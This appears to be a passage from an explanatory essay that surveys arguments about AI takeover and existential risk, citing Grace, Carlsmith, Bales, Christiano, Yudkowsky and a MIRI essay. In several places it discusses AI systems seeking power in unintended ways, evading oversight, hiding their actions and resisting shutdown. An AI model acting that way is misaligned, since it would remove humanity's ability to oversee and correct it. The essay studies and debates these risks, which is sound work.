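In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts questions whether there is enough room to improve on human performance for AI to overpower humanity. Grace calls this the question of headroom and lists it among the gaps in the usual argument for existential risk ("x-risk"). People can already solve a Rubik's cube about as reliably as any machine could. Forks are perhaps 95% as good as they can be, so a machine that designed them twice as fast wouldn't make forks twice as good.

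Grace expects much more headroom where people use clumsy methods, or where doing the same thinking faster is worth more. In a contest, a small improvement can decide who wins, however good both sides already are, but it doesn't add to the prize, and the other side can improve too. She imagines superb machine prosecutors facing superb machine defence lawyers, with verdicts staying much the same. She guesses that there is a lot of headroom overall, but doesn't think this is obvious.

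The other side in a conflict with an AI would presumably have AI too. Grace argues that the proper comparison is between an AI that pursues its own goals and a person using equally advanced tools that have no goals. An AI artist would easily have outpaced any illustrator in 2015, but by late 2022 people with image generators might almost have kept up. She gives three reasons the AI with its own goals might still do better: people may be unable to build an equivalent tool, an agent can fit each part of a job to the final aim, and using your own abilities is quicker than operating a tool. She thinks the delay from operating a tool matters little for a large one-off task such as a scientific project.

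That comparison is less reassuring about an AI's attempt to seize power. Such an attempt would probably be a fast-changing strategic situation, and Grace herself expects independent AI to have a substantial advantage in those. People with tools would do better against an AI that needed years of research before it could make the attempt.

Her third counterargument is that employers can't see what an AI system really wants, so they have a reason to prefer a person with tools even if the AI does the job slightly better. *Takeover Not Required*, an essay in a MIRI series whose authors speak for themselves, in effect replies to this. Its example is two investment firms with equally good trading AIs. One has a team that studies every recommendation before acting on it, and the other does whatever its AI recommends. If the AIs are better than human traders, the second firm can make hundreds or thousands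 more trades a day and will earn far more.

The reply works best where results come quickly and a bad decision does little harm. A trading firm finds out within days whether its AI makes money. Nobody can check in the same way whether an AI would behave well the first time it had a chance to take control of an army. A general therefore has better grounds for Grace's kind of caution, though competition may push him to take the risk anyway.

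In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) reply to all of Grace's counterarguments. They think that earlier work already answers some of them, and that others no longer apply if the argument for existential risk is changed slightly. If the revised argument is about many AI systems gaining influence over years, for example, it doesn't matter much that one system couldn't out-invent all of society. The revised premises need their own evidence, though. Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but doesn't see how anyone could come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

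### When an AI gains power, who loses it?

We could know what an AI system gets and still not know what happens to people. The philosopher Adam Bales separates the two in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024). He asks what it means for AI systems to have power and for people to lose it, and what would have to be true for the first to lead to the second.

One side can gain power without the other losing any. An AI that runs a country's electricity grid has a lot of power because it could black out every city. If the grid company can still replace it within hours, people have kept the power that matters most here. But if nobody remembers how to run the grid without the AI, people have lost that power, even if the AI never does anything they dislike.

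People can also lose power without any AI system getting what it wants. Suppose a hundred companies each use an AI to buy land and electricity, and the systems bid against one another until ordinary people can afford neither. Each AI gets only a small fraction of what it wanted, so on the strong reading all hundred have failed, but the result for people could still be terrible.

### Does anyone need the step?

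In the comments below Yudkowsky's article on efficiency, Christiano said he had seen very few arguments about superintelligence that relied on epistemic efficiency, which he took to mean roughly being smarter than people in every way. The arguments usually concern systems that are smarter in some ways, and he saw no qualitative change in the safety problem when a system becomes smarter in every way. He thought efficiency was sufficient for many interesting results but necessary for almost none of them.

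He added that assuming an AI is smarter in every way makes the safety problem easier. An AI that understands people at least as well as a college graduate does will know what they meant by a request, whereas a powerful system with gaps in its understanding may misread the request and do damage.

Yudkowsky conceded in his reply on Arbital that efficiency is "often overpowered as an assumption". He defended it as something to expect from enough cognitive ability, and as a short answer to people who imagine a brilliant machine overlooking a plan they can see themselves. He also used it to distinguish superintelligences from weaker things people compare them to, such as corporations.

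This last use responds to a real objection. Grace takes the standard argument for catastrophe and substitutes "corporation" for "AI". Corporations pursue goals that differ from the public's, and they can do things that no individual could, yet few people expect them to end the world. She argues that if this is because corporations are made of people, or aren't clever or coherent enough, the argument about AI should include that reason. Efficiency could be the difference that the argument leaves out. Another candidate is not depending on human staff, which may matter more, since a corporation that set out to harm everyone would need its own employees to cooperate.

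Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) presents a case for catastrophe that doesn't use the step. He divides the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People become able to build AI systems that plan, understand their strategic situation and have advanced abilities, at a feasible cost | 65% |
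| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage | 65% |
| This grows, in aggregate, until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

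Multiplied together, these come to about 5%. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Carlsmith's fifth premise is that the systems would succeed, and he thought it slightly more likely to be false than true. He doesn't derive it from efficiency. By "advanced abilities" he means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring a lot of power, such as research, hacking or persuasion, so a system could qualify and still make mistakes that a child would notice. If great ability did guarantee success, his overall probability of catastrophe would rise from about 5% to about 13%. If the probability of success were only 10%, the overall figure would be a little over 1%. His estimate depends heavily on this premise, but someone can accept his case without believing that efficient systems always win.

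### Catastrophe by easier routes

The words "in aggregate" in Carlsmith's fifth premise allow for many systems acting at once. Grace likewise thinks that the outcome depends on how much thinking AI systems do in total. They probably couldn't take over the world if together they were slightly more capable than the mathematician John von Neumann, but probably could if they matched a million human civilisations. It also matters how much of that thinking serves the systems' own goals instead of the work people gave them, and whether those goals agree. A takeover therefore doesn't require any single system to be efficient relative to humanity.

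The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Axios adds that they would have to get much better at planning on their own over long periods, hiding what they do, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut them down. A system could improve at all five and still make many mistakes that people could predict.

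People may also hand over control without a fight, which is the main argument of MIRI's essay. AI systems get access to important work because they are useful. In 2016, Google used DeepMind's AI to cut the energy needed to cool its servers by 40%. Better systems are given more work, so the first one capable of threatening humanity will probably already be running much of the economy. The essay still assumes a superintelligence whose goals are incompatible with human survival, but it would not have to break into other systems to gain control.

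By then, switching it off would do serious harm. If a hospital saves 200 patients a week with AI and used to save 100 without it, removing the AI will look like killing 100 people a week. After Thomas Edison died in 1931, the American government considered cutting off all electricity for two minutes in his honour. Critics objected to the cost and the danger, so President Hoover led a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights instead. According to the essay, governments that can't agree on much else probably wouldn't agree to a far longer shutdown because of a threat that many people didn't believe in.

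The Edison story is weaker evidence than it looks, because a credible emergency is a much better reason to risk lives than a tribute. The essay also gives some reason for optimism. It notes that AI is making it cheaper to switch between software systems. This should also make it easier to replace a suspect AI with a rival product, though that wouldn't help if every available product had the same fault.

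Humanity could also lose control more slowly, with no single culprit. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* distinguishes a sudden event caused by a rogue AI from "gradual disempowerment", and thinks humanity is more likely than not to lose its power and die out one way or the other.

Handing over control would also change the known-plan argument. H may be low for an AI on a locked-down server, but if an AI runs the power stations, the ports and the payment systems, almost anybody could think of a way for it to defeat humanity. H would then be high because of the control people had given the AI, which would hardly need to be smarter than they are.
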